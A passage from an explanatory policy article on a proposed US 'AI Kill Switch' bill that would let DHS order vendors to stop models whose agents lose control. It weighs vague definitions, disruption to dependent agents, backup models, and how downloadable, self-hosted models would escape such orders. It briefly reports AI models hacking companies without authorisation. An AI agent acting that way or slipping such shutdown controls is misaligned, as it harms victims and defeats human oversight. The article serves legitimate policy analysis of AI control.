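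The critics have a stronger case against the definition of lost control, which could cover almost any malfunction. The official who gave the order would also decide whether to reconsider it. DHS would have five days to decide, during which the order would stay in force, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring every kind of incident to involve actual or imminent serious harm.

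Disruption to services that depend on a model is harder to avoid by redrafting the bill. Most of the leading agents run on models from three companies, so an order against one model could stop thousands of agents mid-task, including some doing important work. When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider the milder steps, the backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but it would not have to require the steps or the backups. An earlier version of a model is probably the most practical backup, but a deployer would have to test it in advance, because an agent that works with one model may make mistakes with another.

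Supporters argue that a reliable way to stop AI agents would help the industry. Mark Beall, who heads an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes on a car, which let people drive fast (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*). Beall expects companies that can shut down their agents to win customers from those that can't. Rail offers a precedent, since Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893. But a train's driver controls its brakes and wants to reach the next station. If customers thought officials might stop their supplier's model without warning, they could just as well prefer a supplier abroad.

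An order to a vendor can't shut down a model that anybody can download, because the vendor can't switch off the copies. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the attack, is one such model. Lieu's bill would have DHS consider how companies release their model weights when it updates the definitions, but the bill's duties are written for vendors that run their models and sell access to them.

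Lieu answers that the danger has so far come from models that only their vendors can run. He told CNBC in August that these "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking companies without authorisation, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That is a good reason to start with the large vendors, but it will become less convincing as downloadable models improve, and a hostile deployer already has strong reason to choose one.

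Perez's emergency authority over infrastructure would cover some of these cases. If B downloaded its model and ran it on servers rented from C, an order to A would achieve nothing, but an order to C could shut down both the model and the agent's program. If B ran the model on a computer in its own office, officials would first have to find out that the agent was B's, then go to the network operator, the power company or the office itself.
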